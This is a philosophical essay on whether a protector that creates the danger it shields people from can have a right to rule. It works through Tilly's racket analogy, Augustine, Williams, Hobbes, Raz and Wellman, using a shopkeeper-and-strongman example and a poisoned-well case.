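# Whether a protector that also creates the danger can hold legitimate authority

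## Tilly's comparison and what legitimate authority means

In a protection racket, someone creates a danger and charges people for protection from it. A strongman might collect a weekly payment from every shop on a street and break the windows of those that refuse. Few people think he has a right to the money. Yet governments also collect money from people who never asked for their services, punish those who refuse to pay, and say that much of the money pays for protection. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what could give a government the right to do this. The question is harder when the protector (any person, company or state that offers or imposes protection, rightly or not) helped create the danger. Many states have helped cause wars, and some companies and states now build dangerous AI while claiming authority to contain it.

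Charles Tilly, an American sociologist and historian, wrote the best-known version of the comparison between states and rackets. He circulated it as a University of Michigan working paper, *Warmaking and Statemaking as Organized Crime* (1982), and published a revised version, *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), in the collection *Bringing the State Back In*.

### Racketeers and legitimate protectors

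Tilly observed that the word "protection" has a comforting tone and an ominous one. It can suggest a sturdy roof or an insurance policy, but also a strongman who makes merchants pay to avoid damage that he himself threatens. Which of these comes to mind depends mainly on the "reality and externality of the threat". (Some online copies of the 1985 chapter misprint "externality" as "eternality".) The threat is real if nobody has invented or exaggerated the danger, and external if the danger arises from causes outside the protector's control.

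Tilly defined a racketeer as someone who creates "both the danger and, at a price, the shield against it". He considered a protector legitimate if he supplies a shield that people need but "has little control over the danger's appearance", especially if he charges no more than his competitors.

Suppose a shopkeeper pays a local strongman to protect her shop. If burglars from another town are targeting her street and the strongman has no dealings with them, the threat is real and external, and he is a legitimate protector in Tilly's sense. If he has made up the burglars, the threat is not real. If he breaks her windows himself, the threat is real but not external.

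Many cases fall in between. The strongman may have started a feud with a gang across the river, whose members now smash windows on his street. Tilly called the difference between the two tones a matter of degree, and he wrote that a government has organized a racket "to the extent that" the threats are imaginary or result from its own activities. One of his examples is a mobster who extorts money from a brothel and may also be, as he claims, its best protection against the police.

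Tilly's definitions, though, don't clearly cover someone who controls whether a danger appears but doesn't produce it. If the strongman holds the only key to a gate at the end of the street and leaves the gate open at night, he produces no burglars but has a good deal of control over whether they turn up. He is not quite Tilly's racketeer or clearly Tilly's legitimate protector.

Tilly thought that governments' protection often qualifies as racketeering by his own standard, because governments commonly simulate, provoke or even fabricate threats of foreign war, and because their repression and taxation are often the largest current threat to their citizens' livelihoods. The point about war fits his definition well, but the point about taxation fits less well because it counts the price of protection as one of the dangers. A taxpayer, like the shopkeeper, pays partly to avoid the penalty for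 not paying, but this is true of every compulsory tax, including one that pays for defence against a wholly external enemy. It therefore cannot distinguish racketeers from legitimate protectors.

### What Tilly claimed and what he did not

Tilly's main claim was that describing rulers as coercive, self-seeking entrepreneurs fits the last few centuries of European history much better than the usual alternatives do. Those alternatives are a social contract, an open market in which armies offer services to willing customers, and a society whose shared norms produce a certain kind of government. He placed banditry, piracy, gangland rivalry, policing and war making on a single continuum.

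Tilly traced the resemblance to how rulers waged war. They fought to check their rivals, and fighting took men, food and money, which they extracted from the people under their control and borrowed from those who had capital. Collecting all this required tax offices, courts and standing forces, which outlasted the wars. None of the rulers set out to create a national state. For much of the period, their subjects would have had trouble telling their protectors from the people who endangered them, since kings expected soldiers to live by looting and commandeering from civilians, and soldiers often became bandits once dismissed.

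Tilly qualified the comparison. He called it an analogy and declined to brand all generals and statesmen as murderers or thieves. The essay grew out of historical work, especially on France after 1600, but he conceded that it offered few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". He also denied that recognizing the role of force means believing that authority rests only on violence. Governments do other things besides protecting people, and some of their subjects may well decide that those services make a monopoly of force worth putting up with. In his account, popular resistance also forced rulers to concede protection and accept limits on what they did.

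So the essay is a poor basis for estimating how many European states were rackets, or for how long. The thin evidence matters less for the moral question of how producing the danger would affect a protector's right to rule. The two tests help with that question even if Tilly was wrong about the Tudors or the Bourbons.

### Legitimacy as the backing of other power-holders

Tilly asked how racketeer governments acquire authority. He described this as a puzzle of both fact and ethics, but his answer was about fact. He took it from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who defined legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a given authority's decisions. On this definition, legitimacy depends less on the people subject to a power than on others who hold power. Tilly added that other authorities are much more likely to back whoever controls substantial force, partly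 because they fear retaliation and partly because they want stable surroundings.

The shopkeeper might complain about the strongman to the police captain, her landlord and the boss who runs the next street. If they all tell her to pay, the strongman is legitimate in Stinchcombe's sense, even though he may still be the person who breaks the windows.

Tilly therefore used the word "legitimate" in two senses. When he opened the 1985 version by calling war making and state making protection rackets "with the advantage of legitimacy", he must have meant something like Stinchcombe's notion, since a racket can have that. When he contrasted the racketeer with the "legitimate protector", he meant someone who does not control the danger, which excludes a well-connected window-breaker. A small revision suggests that he noticed a related difficulty. In the 1982 paper he wrote that racketeers operate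 without the "authority" of governments, but by 1985 he had changed the word to "sanctity", which implies only that people treat governments as special, not that they are right to.

The political philosopher A. John Simmons has argued that no descriptive notion of this kind can establish a moral right. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), he noted that recognition by other states is at best an unreliable guide to moral legitimacy. He objected more strongly to the tradition that follows the sociologist Max Weber and bases legitimacy on the subjects' beliefs. If belief were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects. People have also often come to feel obligated to rulers whose only hold over them was irresistible power. A shopkeeper who has paid for twenty years may sincerely think that the strongman is entitled to his 50 dollars, but her belief does not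 give him a right to the money.

None of this refutes Tilly, who wanted to explain how states gained and kept power. A descriptive notion of legitimacy serves that purpose well, but it leaves open the ethical half of his puzzle, whether a protector that also creates the danger can have rightful authority.

### Power, de facto authority and legitimate authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* distinguishes authority from political power, which works through threats and offers. The strongman has power over the shopkeeper if he can frighten her into paying him 50 dollars. He has de facto authority if people mostly obey his commands, for example by closing their shops at eight and refusing deliveries after dark because he said so. Many theorists add that at least some of those who obey must believe he is entitled to command. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas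 Hobbes and the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin did not require this belief. The definition without it is more useful for comparing states with rackets, because it leaves open whether people obey out of fear or conviction.

Legitimate authority is a moral right to rule, but philosophers disagree about what that right includes. In the weakest sense, it is only a moral permission to coerce. An army that occupies a territory after a just war may have this permission, even though the inhabitants do nothing wrong by trying to escape. On most accounts, those ruled also have a duty to comply, or at least not to interfere. On the most demanding accounts, they owe the ruler obedience because he has commanded something, whatever the merits of the command.

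Because of that last feature, an order about closing time tests the strongman's authority better than his rule against robbery does. The shopkeeper had a duty not to rob the baker next door before he forbade it. If he orders her to close at eight, any duty she has to do so must come from his authority.

The difference between complying with the strongman and not interfering with him also matters. The shopkeeper should probably not trip him while he is chasing a burglar, but it does not follow that she must pay him or close when he tells her to. The encyclopedia entry reasonably cautions that the two duties can overlap in practice, since a baseball player who ignores the umpire's rulings is already interfering with the umpire's job. That is more plausible for an umpire, whose whole job is to give rulings, than for a strongman, who can catch burglars whether or not the shop closes at eight.

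Hobbes is an exception to this division, because he held that anyone able to do the work of a de facto authority deserves obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* adds that for Hobbes, people can create a sovereign by promising to obey a power that threatens them, and that such a sovereign is as legitimate as one they set up by agreement among themselves. On that view, the strongman can have a right to rule despite his threats, provided he actually keeps people safe.

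### Justifying a protector and showing that it is legitimate

Someone who rejects Hobbes's view can still think that the street is better off with the strongman than without him. The central distinction in Simmons's article is between that judgment and the judgment that the strongman has a right to rule. In his account, justifying the state means answering the anarchist by showing that some achievable type of state is morally acceptable on balance and preferable to every feasible arrangement without a state. Showing that a particular state is legitimate means showing that it has a right, held against particular people, to be the only one that imposes binding duties on them, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they do not.

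Simmons argues from ordinary business that something can be justified without having authority over a particular person. A firm's efficiency, generosity and usefulness may make its existence a good thing, but they don't give it a right to have you as a client. Nor do people generally think that someone who hands out benefits nobody asked for may then order the recipients about. In the most favourable case, the strongman charges a fair price to guard against real burglars he had nothing to do with. That may justify having him on the street, and he may have authority over the baker if the baker agreed to his terms. But on Simmons's account he has no authority over the shopkeeper, who agreed to nothing, however many burglars he catches. Simmons drew the same conclusion about a minimal state of the kind the philosopher Robert Nozick defended, which protects everybody and redistributes nothing.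 If it were imposed on a people entirely by force, it would have no greater right to enforce justice than some group of its own subjects.

Exclusive authority is a claimed right to do something and to forbid others to do it. *Justifying the State, Individual Uptake, and Territorial Annexation* (Li, 2024) treats it as the key to Simmons's distinction. Anyone may step in to stop an assault without wronging the attacker, so several protectors could be justified in working the same street at once, and their activities might overlap or even collide. A protector needs no special standing to chase burglars, but it does need special standing to forbid a shopkeeper to hire her cousin as a night guard.

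Historically, rulers pressed this claim hardest. The Tudors broke up the English lords' private armed bands and razed their fortresses. In France, Louis XIII's minister Richelieu was declaring a royal monopoly of force by the later 1620s, though Tilly says the doctrine took another half-century to become effective. According to Tilly, rulers who wanted to profit from providing protection needed their competitors to yield. An exclusive claim with that origin could still be rightful, but the usefulness of the ruler's protection does not establish that it is, since a competitor's protection might have been useful too.

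Simmons acknowledged that most contemporary political philosophers do not separate justification from legitimacy as sharply as he does. Many follow Immanuel Kant, who argued that people living without common laws make one another's rights insecure simply by being neighbours. Each person therefore has an obligation to enter a society under coercive law, so the argument for having a state is also the argument for obeying it. By this argument, the shopkeeper on the street who refuses every arrangement makes the baker's rights insecure, because the baker has no assurance about how she will behave.

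Simmons replied that if the neighbours already have the security they want, one person's refusal to join them threatens them very little. He added that an obligation to enter some civil society is not obviously an obligation to enter the one that happens to claim her. The second reply seems the stronger when several protectors are available, because a duty to accept one of them gives her no reason to accept this strongman in particular. It is much weaker when there is only one. But then it matters why there is only one, and the strongman may have driven the others off.

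There are three competing views on whether a protector who created the danger can have a right to rule. The first is that creating the danger forfeits any right his protection might otherwise have earned him. The second is that it is enough that he now gives people protection they need. The third is that only their free agreement can give him a right to rule, however useful he is. The disagreement depends on who counts as having caused the danger, whether the people he protects gain from the arrangement and compared with what baseline, and whether extortion at the start still undermines his right to rule years after it stopped.

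## The view that making the danger forfeits the right to rule

The suspicion that a ruler may be only a successful criminal is much older than Tilly's essay. Augustine of Hippo, a bishop in Roman North Africa, raised it early in the fifth century in *The City of God*, in a chapter headed *How Like Kingdoms Without Justice are to Robberies*. He asked what a kingdom without justice is except large-scale robbery.

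### Augustine's robber bands

Augustine argued that a gang of robbers shares features that might seem to distinguish a kingdom. It has a leader whose commands its members accept, an agreement that holds them together, and a rule for dividing the loot. If enough desperate men join, the gang occupies towns, conquers peoples and comes to be called a kingdom. It acquires that name, he wrote, "not by the removal of covetousness, but by the addition of impunity".

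Augustine illustrated this with a story from Cicero. Alexander the Great asks a captured pirate why he makes the sea unsafe, and the pirate gives an answer that Augustine thought was right. He says he does it for the same reason that Alexander conquers the world, but people call him a robber because he has only "a petty ship" and call Alexander an emperor because he has a great fleet.

Impunity is close to what Tilly, following Stinchcombe, called legitimacy. A gang that nobody can punish, and whose decisions other powerful people back, is fully legitimate in this sense. Augustine argued that a gang can gain this impunity and backing without becoming any more just. The robbers' agreement doesn't make the gang more just either, because they made it with one another and not with the people they rob.

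Still, Augustine's pirate differs from a racketeer because he takes what he wants without offering anyone protection. The chapter therefore supports only the general claim that power without justice is not rightful authority. To apply that claim to Tilly's case, one must also explain why it is unjust for a protector to rule people in return for protecting them from a danger it created.

### Young on the protector's bargain

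In "The Logic of Masculinist Protection" (2003), the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young began with a household in which a loving husband and father faces outside dangers on his family's behalf. In return, his wife lets him judge what those dangers are and what they require. Young thought that officials offer citizens the same bargain in an emergency, promising safety in return for trust and obedience. Citizens who accept give up their standing to question those officials.

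In *Modernity, Emancipatory Values, and Power*, Young (2005) later explained that her target was the administration of George W. Bush, which she thought had used the image of the loving protector to justify war abroad and fewer civil liberties at home. She allowed that women can also be protectors, for example as soldiers, and that many men are in the position of the fearful citizen.

In a companion essay, *Feminist Reactions to the Contemporary Security Regime* (2003), she wrote that people under a security regime live in "an oppressive protection racket". Susan Rae Peterson had already used the term "protection racket" in feminist philosophy, subtitling a 1977 paper on rape "The state as a male protection racket".

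By Tilly's definition, the charge of racketeering is surprising, because the attacks of September 11, 2001 were real and the US government did not carry them out. The charge makes more sense if it is about who can check the protector's claims. A protector who decides what counts as a threat, and whom nobody may question, can exaggerate a threat without anyone noticing. A wife who has stopped asking about the burglars cannot find out whether there are any. This shows only that a racket would be easy to run and hard to detect, not that the protector is exaggerating. That is a weaker charge, but it is a good reason to make the protector prove that the danger is real and that he did not cause it.

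### The argument in premises

Augustine supplies the idea that injustice can deprive power of authority, and Young shows how a protector can help to define the need that he then meets. The argument that creating the danger defeats a claim to rule needs both ideas. In steps, it runs:

1. A right to rule that rests on protection comes from the subjects' need for protection.
2. Nobody gains a right over other people from a need that he wrongfully created in them.
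3. This protector wrongfully created its subjects' need for protection.
4. So this protector has no right to rule them that rests on protection.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. If nobody on the street had anything to fear, the strongman couldn't justify his orders as protection. This premise alone defeats the claim to authority of a strongman who made up the burglars, since his customers only believe that they need him.

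The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Suppose the strongman sets fire to the bakery and then puts the fire out. This does the baker some good, but the strongman can't charge for it, because he lit the fire and so already owed it to the baker to put it out. Doing what you already owe people doesn't normally put them in your debt, and it is even harder to see how it could entitle you to give them orders. John Locke made a related point about a robber who extorts a promise.

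Courts have a similar maxim, that no one may profit from his own wrong. In 1889 New York's highest court relied on it to stop a young man from inheriting under the will of the grandfather he had poisoned. The maxim has exceptions. In many legal systems a trespasser who openly occupies land for long enough can end up owning it. That rule is usually justified by settled expectations, not by anything the trespasser earned by trespassing. Whether time could also give a right to rule to a regime that took power by force is a separate question.

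The word "wrongfully" is important in both premises that contain it. A government that shelters refugees from a neighbouring tyrant may provoke him to attack, but few people would say that it had lost its right to organize the defence by doing so. People could also dispute how much a protector must contribute to a danger, and in what way, to count as having created it.

The conclusion still leaves the strongman free to claim authority on some other ground, such as the baker's consent. It also leaves intact any claim he has from guarding the street against burglars he had nothing to do with. It doesn't allow him to stop protecting people, either. If the feud he started brings the gang across the river, he ought to confront it.

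"Forfeits" is also slightly the wrong word, because people forfeit things they once had, and the argument shows only that a protector never gained a certain right. If a government with a right to rule wrongfully provokes a war, the four steps imply that the war gives it no new powers. To show that it has lost the powers it had before, we would need a further premise, such as that a sufficiently serious betrayal of the people it protects ends its authority over them.

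### Williams's basic legitimation demand

Someone could reject premise 2, which is a moral principle. The philosopher Bernard Williams tried to reach a similar result without starting from a moral principle. In his posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he called the securing of order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation the "first" political question, because people can't solve or even raise other political questions until they have some answer to it. They have to keep answering it, since order can always break down again.

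Williams took the question from Hobbes but disagreed with him about what counts as an answer. He held that a state must secure order to be legitimate, but that securing order is not always enough. He pointed out that even Hobbes could not have accepted a reign of terror, because terror was what the state was supposed to save people from. If one group's power over another is to be a solution and "not itself be part of the problem", there must be a way to explain to the less powerful group how the solution differs from the problem, and the explanation can't just be that the powerful group won. Williams called this requirement the basic legitimation demand.

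He also held that the demand arises whenever one party coerces another and claims that the other would be wrong to fight back. His contrasting example was Sparta, which held a people called the helots in a form of slavery. The Spartans openly regarded the helots as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on them when taking office. Sparta claimed no authority over the helots, so helots who revolted were just fighting back in a war. A strongman who only tells a shopkeeper "pay or I'll break your windows" is in the same position as the Spartans, but if he adds that she would be wrong to refuse, he owes her a justification.

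It is hard to see how the window-breaker could justify his power to the woman he charges for protection, because that power is the same danger she fears, and she pays him a weekly fee not to use it.

A protector who provoked an outside enemy has a better answer than one who attacks his own subjects, since he fights the people who attack them. But Williams listed coercion, pain, torture, humiliation, suffering and death as things people can reasonably fear, and he added that the fear need not be of the state. A ruler whose wars lead raiders to attack a village is plausibly part of that village's problem, even if his own soldiers behave well. Williams did not work through a case like this. Applying his demand to it means asking whether the ruler's power, taken as a whole, removes more of what the villagers fear than it adds, and whether he could truthfully tell them so. His approach is therefore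 more careful than a rule that disqualifies a protector for any danger he has wrongfully caused.

Williams also thought that what counts as an acceptable answer depends on time and place. He thought it silly to call every non-liberal state of the past illegitimate, but held that under modern conditions only some form of liberal state meets the demand. So he could judge a seventeenth-century king who went looking for wars less harshly than a government that did so today. He also said that liberal states recognize a right of free speech in the first instance because citizens and others need to know whether the state is meeting the demand. This bears on Young's bargain, because a protector who asks people to stop questioning him takes away their means of finding out whether he is helping to create the danger.

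### When acceptance does not count

Many protectors would answer that their subjects accept them. Williams replied with what he called the critical theory principle, that acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is meant to support produced the acceptance. Simmons similarly objected that if such acceptance counted, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination. Williams thought the principle was sound but that it was hard to decide what "produced by" means. A government helps produce almost anyone's acceptance of it, if only through its schools.

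The difficulty is worse when the protector created the danger. Suppose the strongman secretly started the feud with the gang across the river. The shopkeeper has seen the gang break windows, and she sincerely believes he is entitled to her 50 dollars. The gang frightened her, not the strongman, but she wouldn't be afraid if he had left the gang alone.

If the strongman has deceived the shopkeeper, a good test of his authority is whether she would still accept it if she knew how the feud began. Geoffrey Hawthorn, who edited Williams's collection, suggested something similar when he wrote that we must hope the disadvantaged can come to see how they came to accept their position. The test works badly against open intimidation, because a shopkeeper who has watched the strongman break windows for twenty years knows where her fear comes from and may still have persuaded herself that he deserves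 the money. In her case it seems better to ask whether she would accept his authority if she could refuse without losing her windows.

Even where the principle applies, it only removes a piece of evidence. If the shopkeeper's acceptance doesn't count, the strongman can no longer cite it, but he may have other evidence. Aytac (2022) raised a different worry in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, arguing that the principle is a criterion about how people come by their beliefs, and that it fits badly with Williams's aim of drawing political norms from practices inherent in political life.

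### Whether Williams relies on a moral premise

Aytac's worry belongs to a longer dispute. Williams wanted to avoid what he called political moralism, which treats political theory as applied morality. He insisted that the demand for a state to justify itself to everyone it coerces came with the idea of politics, because politics exists to replace a situation in which some people terrorize others. Sleat (2010), in *Bernard Williams and the possibility of a realist political theory*, doubted that Williams had avoided moralism. He asked why a state must justify itself to everyone it coerces, and not only to people of the right religion, tribe or class. If slaves had no moral significance, Sleat argued, it would be irrelevant to a state's legitimacy that nobody had justified their slavery to them. So Williams seemed to need the premise that all people matter, which the liberals he criticized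 also start from. Sleat suggested keeping the demand but letting historical circumstances determine to whom a state must justify itself.

Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, replied to the charge that Williams relies on a hidden premise about equal worth. Hall argued that a state creates the demand for justification by claiming authority. A state that tells people they owe it allegiance but offers them no justification comes close to contradicting itself, whatever anyone thinks about equal worth. Sparta owed the helots no such justification because it never claimed their allegiance. Voinea, in *A Realist Critique of Moralism in Politics*, likewise concluded that the charge comes from misreading Williams.

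Hall's reply fits protectors well. A racketeer who claims no authority has none for us to assess, and one who does claim it must justify it. But the reply leaves out people whom a protector endangers without claiming to rule them. If the strongman's feud endangers families across the river, they have no complaint against him under the demand. Williams agreed that slavery like the helots' surely violates rights, but he said that explaining why would take a longer account.

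The philosopher Charles Larmore made an objection that is harder to rebut. He argued that, whatever triggers the demand, any answer to it must include some idea of when coercion is just. That idea must hold before the state has authority, because its authority depends on it. Hall granted that our judgments about which justifications make sense are normative. He denied that this turns the demand into applied moral philosophy, since Williams was explaining what must be in place for there to be politics rather than war.

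That may be a fair account of what Williams was doing, but we still need a moral judgment when someone answers the demand. If the strongman says, "I provoked the gang, and that is why you need me," and we reject this as a justification, we are relying on something very like premise 2. Williams adds a reason why the strongman can't dismiss the question. He has told the shopkeeper that she would be wrong to resist, so he has already accepted that something more than force is at stake.

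Hall's reading also weakens the claim that making the danger forfeits the right to rule. On this reading, subjects confer legitimacy, and a state needs acceptance from a substantial number of them but not all. If most people on the street knew all about the feud and freely accepted the strongman anyway, he would apparently be legitimate. Making the danger would make a protector's power hard to justify and his subjects' acceptance suspect, but it wouldn't automatically disqualify him.

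Secrecy can suggest that a protector lacks legitimate authority. Hall cited the political theorist Mark Philp, who observed that the Nazi regime carried out its most abhorrent policies in secret and argued that making them public would have forfeited its claim to a right to rule. A protector who has fabricated or provoked a threat usually has the same reason to hide what he did.

### Whether almost every state would fail

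The main objection to this view is that it would leave almost no state with a right to rule. Tilly thought that governments commonly provoke or fabricate threats of war. Cicero had made a similar point about conquest. Political Theology's *Piracy, Politics, and Proximate Justice* quotes Philus, who tells the pirate story in Cicero's dialogue, as saying that very few nations would have any country left if they gave back what they had usurped. The dialogue also contained a defence of empire, that Rome ruled its provinces justly because it kept lawless men there from doing harm. Because that defence appeals to protection, it is weak for any province where the Roman army was itself the main danger.

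In Book 19 of *The City of God*, Augustine took up Cicero's definition of a republic as the good of a people, and of a people as a group united by a shared sense of right and common interests. He argued that there is no right without justice, and that justice gives everyone their due. In his view, the Romans did not give God his due because they worshipped demons, so there had never been a Roman republic.

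A few chapters later, under the heading *The Definition Which Must Be Given of a People and a Republic*, Augustine tried another definition, on which a people is a group of reasonable beings who agree about what they love. By this standard Rome, Athens, Egypt and Babylon were all peoples and had republics, and each was better or worse depending on what it loved. He still said that they lacked true justice. The second definition therefore allows us to rank imperfect states, but it doesn't show that any of them had a right to rule.

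One could accept that almost no state has the right to rule. Simmons accepts a similar conclusion, for different reasons. Hall thinks that theories like his should start from what political rule is actually like, instead of starting from a moral standard and applying it to politics. A standard that condemns most states may still be correct, since most states may deserve it. The more serious problem is that if a warlord and an elected government that once exaggerated a threat both simply fail the standard, it can't help anyone decide which of them to obey.

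A better reply is that creating danger damages a state's authority by degree. Tilly treated racketeering as a matter of degree. Williams held that the considerations supporting legitimacy come in degrees, and that a simple division into legitimate and illegitimate states is artificial and useful only for certain purposes. It's less clear what a partial right to rule would be. One possibility is that the state has authority over some people and not others. Hall suggested that a state can have a political relationship with most of its population while merely subordinating the rest, and he gave paramilitary Catholics in Northern Ireland in the recent past as an example. Another possibility is that the duty to obey becomes weaker, so that smaller reasons can outweigh it.

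The other reply is that authority can fail for one function and survive for another. The argument, as set out in premises, defeats only claims that rest on the need the protector wrongfully created. A government that lied its way into a war would gain no right from that war to conscript people or censor newspapers. Its courts could still try burglars, because it didn't create the need for courts. Read this way, the argument undermines particular powers, especially the emergency powers that governments claim when they say the country is in danger, and rarely the authority of a whole state.

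A state's part in creating a danger can't always be separated from the rest of what it does. The same taxes pay for the judges and the army, and a citizen can't withhold only the army's share. A state that has taught its citizens not to question it about one danger may also be harder to question about everything else.

The reply is also least comfortable when the danger is great and only the protector who made it can contain it. His claim to authority is weakest when it comes to containing that danger, which is also where disobedience would do the most harm. Suppose the gang is on its way and the strongman orders everyone indoors. Someone who accepts the forfeiture argument can say that the neighbours should stay in for one another's sake, since anybody who wanders about may get others hurt, but that they don't owe it to him. He would get most of the obedience he wanted, but no right to charge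 for the night's work or to drive off the cousin who offers to stand guard. If somebody else becomes able to hold off the gang safely, he has no right to stay in charge.

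## The view that protection given now is enough

On the second view of authority, a protector's right to command depends on what he does for people now, so one who created the danger can have as good a claim to rule as one who had nothing to do with it. When the gang is on its way, the neighbours have to decide whether to obey the strongman tonight. His part in starting the feud doesn't change what will happen to them if they go outside, and on this view it doesn't change his right to command them either.

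### Hobbes on protection and obedience

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the execution of Charles I, when many English people were unsure whether they owed anything to the government that had killed their king. In chapter 21 he held that subjects must obey a sovereign only while he can protect them. He argued that people submit to a ruler in order to be safe, and that no agreement can remove their right to protect themselves when nobody else can. By this reasoning, a shopkeeper who obeys a strongman in return for protection from a gang has no obligation to him once he can no longer keep the gang out, even if the strongman has protected the street for twenty years.

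Hobbes applied the principle to conquest in the book's last chapter, *A Review, and Conclusion*. He argued that an ordinary subject may submit to an invader once the invader's garrisons control his means of living, because his old ruler has stopped protecting him. A soldier has to wait to submit until his own side can no longer keep an army in the field and feed him.

Hobbes held that a conquered person owes obedience only if he has submitted as well as received protection. A promise made from fear of death counts as submission, but a prisoner in chains owes his captor nothing. Hobbes also counted anyone who lives openly under a conqueror's protection as having submitted, so very few people are exempt.

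Hobbes treated children in much the same way. He held that an infant left outside to die owes obedience to whoever finds and feeds it, because people are presumed to promise obedience to anyone who has the power to save or destroy them. A strongman has that power over the shopkeeper's livelihood whether he guards the windows or breaks them, and Hobbes saw no need to separate the two cases.

Hobbes recognized that rulers could do harm. He wrote that kingdoms enlarge their territory on the plea that they fear invasion, and that they do so justly if they have no other way to be secure. He denied subjects the right to hold such things against a ruler because nobody could settle the dispute. If some subjects say that the sovereign has broken the terms of his rule and others deny it, they have no judge above them and will have to fight it out. He thought it equally dangerous for rulers to base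 their title on the justice of the wars that brought them to power, since hardly any state has beginnings that "can in conscience be justified" and every later rebel could make the same argument.

So Hobbes's case depends on the claim that people can't judge their protector without losing his protection. He challenged his critics to name a state that had avoided sedition and civil war even though its ruler had less than absolute power. Today they could name several, because courts in many countries have ruled against their own governments, sometimes over emergency powers, and no war followed. Hobbes's claim is more convincing about the street, where no court can overrule the strongman and the gang is close.

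Hobbes did allow one exception. Nobody can give up the right to defend his own body, so if the strongman comes to kill the shopkeeper, she may fight back, whatever she has promised. Even a justly condemned criminal has this right, so it doesn't depend on the ruler having done wrong. But it is very narrow. The baker may not help her, and it gives her no right to resist the strongman if he has merely exposed her to someone else's violence.

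### Raz's service conception

Hobbes gave the sovereign nearly unlimited authority in return for keeping people alive. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a more modest theory and set out its main parts in 1986. He called it the service conception because it holds that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, calls it the most prominent and influential theory of legitimate authority.

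The first part, the dependence thesis, is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Suppose the strongman has lookouts on the bridge and tells the shops each evening whether to close early. The shopkeeper already has reasons for and against closing, since she needs the evening's takings but must not get her young assistant hurt. The strongman satisfies the thesis if he bases his order on those reasons, but not if he orders her to close because his brother runs a rival late-night shop.

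The normal justification thesis gives a test for whether the strongman has authority. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, the normal way to establish authority is to show that the subject will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting the directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons herself. Suppose the shopkeeper, judging from her window, would decide wrongly whether to close on 20 evenings out of 100, while the strongman, who has lookouts, would be wrong on 5. If getting these evenings right is all that matters, she does better by closing when he says so.

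According to the pre-emption thesis, she should then let his order replace some of her own reasons instead of adding it to them. Suppose she overrules him on the 10 evenings when she feels most sure that he is wrong, and he is in fact right on 8 of them. She will make 8 mistakes on those evenings and repeat his 3 mistakes on the remaining 90, for a total of 11. If she had followed him every evening, she would have made only his 5. She does worse because his lookouts have already taken account of how quiet the bridge seems, and she weighs it again.

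She doesn't have to obey the strongman blindly. Raz allowed exceptions for clear cases, such as an evening when she has just watched the police arrest the whole gang. If she could also tell which doubtful cases were exceptions, she wouldn't need him.

The resulting authority covers only some people and some matters. A retired detective who lives on the same street and knows the gang better than the lookouts do has no duty to close when told. The strongman has no authority over what the shopkeeper stocks, unless he knows more about that too. Raz's independence condition also requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding for oneself. The shopkeeper might choose a better husband by following the strongman's orders, but it is more important that she make that choice herself.

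Consent has only a marginal role in Raz's view. According to Kirby, Raz thought it could make the difference for a regime that almost met the conditions, but could not by itself make an authority legitimate. This view is very different from that of Simmons, who requires consent.

### Wellman on rescue

Simmons had argued that a firm's usefulness gives it no right to have you as a client. The philosopher Christopher Wellman answered this by pointing to the benefits the state gives other people. George Klosko's *Samaritanism and Political Obligation* (2003) recounts his main example. Alice and Beth are out walking when Beth has a heart attack. Beth will die unless Alice gets her to a hospital at once, and the only way to do that is to take a car that Carolyn has left unlocked nearby. Wellman thinks that Alice may take it without asking, because other people's peril can limit our rights over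 what is ours.

In his half of *Is There a Duty to Obey the Law?*, a 2005 book written with Simmons, Wellman argued that life without a state would be "horribly chaotic and perilous" for nearly everyone. A state can prevent this only by coercing everybody in its territory, including those who don't want its protection. It may coerce them to protect the others if the burden on each person is reasonable. So the strongman may make the shopkeeper pay her share even if she wants no protection, provided the baker would otherwise be in serious danger and there is no gentler way to prevent it.

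This establishes a permission to coerce, which is weaker than a right to be obeyed. To support a duty to obey the law, Wellman added that everyone has a duty to help people in peril, and that obeying the law is each person's fair share of that work.

Alice may take the car even if she caused the heart attack herself, by putting something in Beth's coffee. She would then have even more reason to take it than a passer-by would. Carolyn would be wrong to block the road to the hospital, even if she knew the whole story. This case is the best evidence for the view that protection given now is enough, because the person who created the danger clearly may impose on someone else to end it.

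But Alice's permission is limited. She may use the car only until Beth reaches the hospital, and she must then return it and pay for the petrol. If Carolyn turns up and offers to drive, Alice has no right to keep driving. A state claims more, since it coerces people for their whole lives and forbids rival rescuers to operate. Wellman can reply that the danger he has in mind never ends and that rival rescuers would bring it back. That may well be true of rival armies, but it is less obviously true of everything else states forbid others to do.

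Hobbes, Raz and Wellman disagree about how much authority a protector gets, but anyone could apply their tests without knowing how the danger began. Hobbes's test depends on who can protect people. Raz's compares how well the shopkeeper does with and without the strongman's orders. Wellman's requires that someone be in peril and that coercion can rescue them without imposing an unreasonable burden. Ignoring the danger's origin is useful when the gang is already on the bridge and there is no time for an inquiry, but it also makes these theories vulnerable to a protector who creates the danger he protects people from.

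### The poisoned well

In a hypothetical village with ten wells, a man poisons the groundwater, and the poison drifts so that only one well is safe on any given day. Only he knows the pattern, and each morning he orders everyone to draw water from the safe well. A villager who chose a well at random would drink poison nine times out of ten.

The poisoner seems to satisfy Raz's theses. The villagers have an excellent reason not to drink poison, he bases his orders on it, and they comply with it far better by obeying him than by choosing for themselves. He also has the power to save or destroy them, and Hobbes would count them as his subjects once they live openly under his protection. Wellman's argument would apparently allow him to stop a stubborn villager from drawing poisoned water for the neighbours' children. But he had no authority over anybody's water before he poisoned the wells. He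 acquired it by doing something terrible, and he can make the villagers need him more by poisoning more wells.

A geologist who found arsenic drifting naturally under another village could give the same orders as the poisoner, with the same results. If all that matters is the protection people get now, her authority is equal to his. Most people will feel that this conclusion is wrong. Another worry is practical, since ambitious people would have a reason to poison if successful poisoners gained authority.

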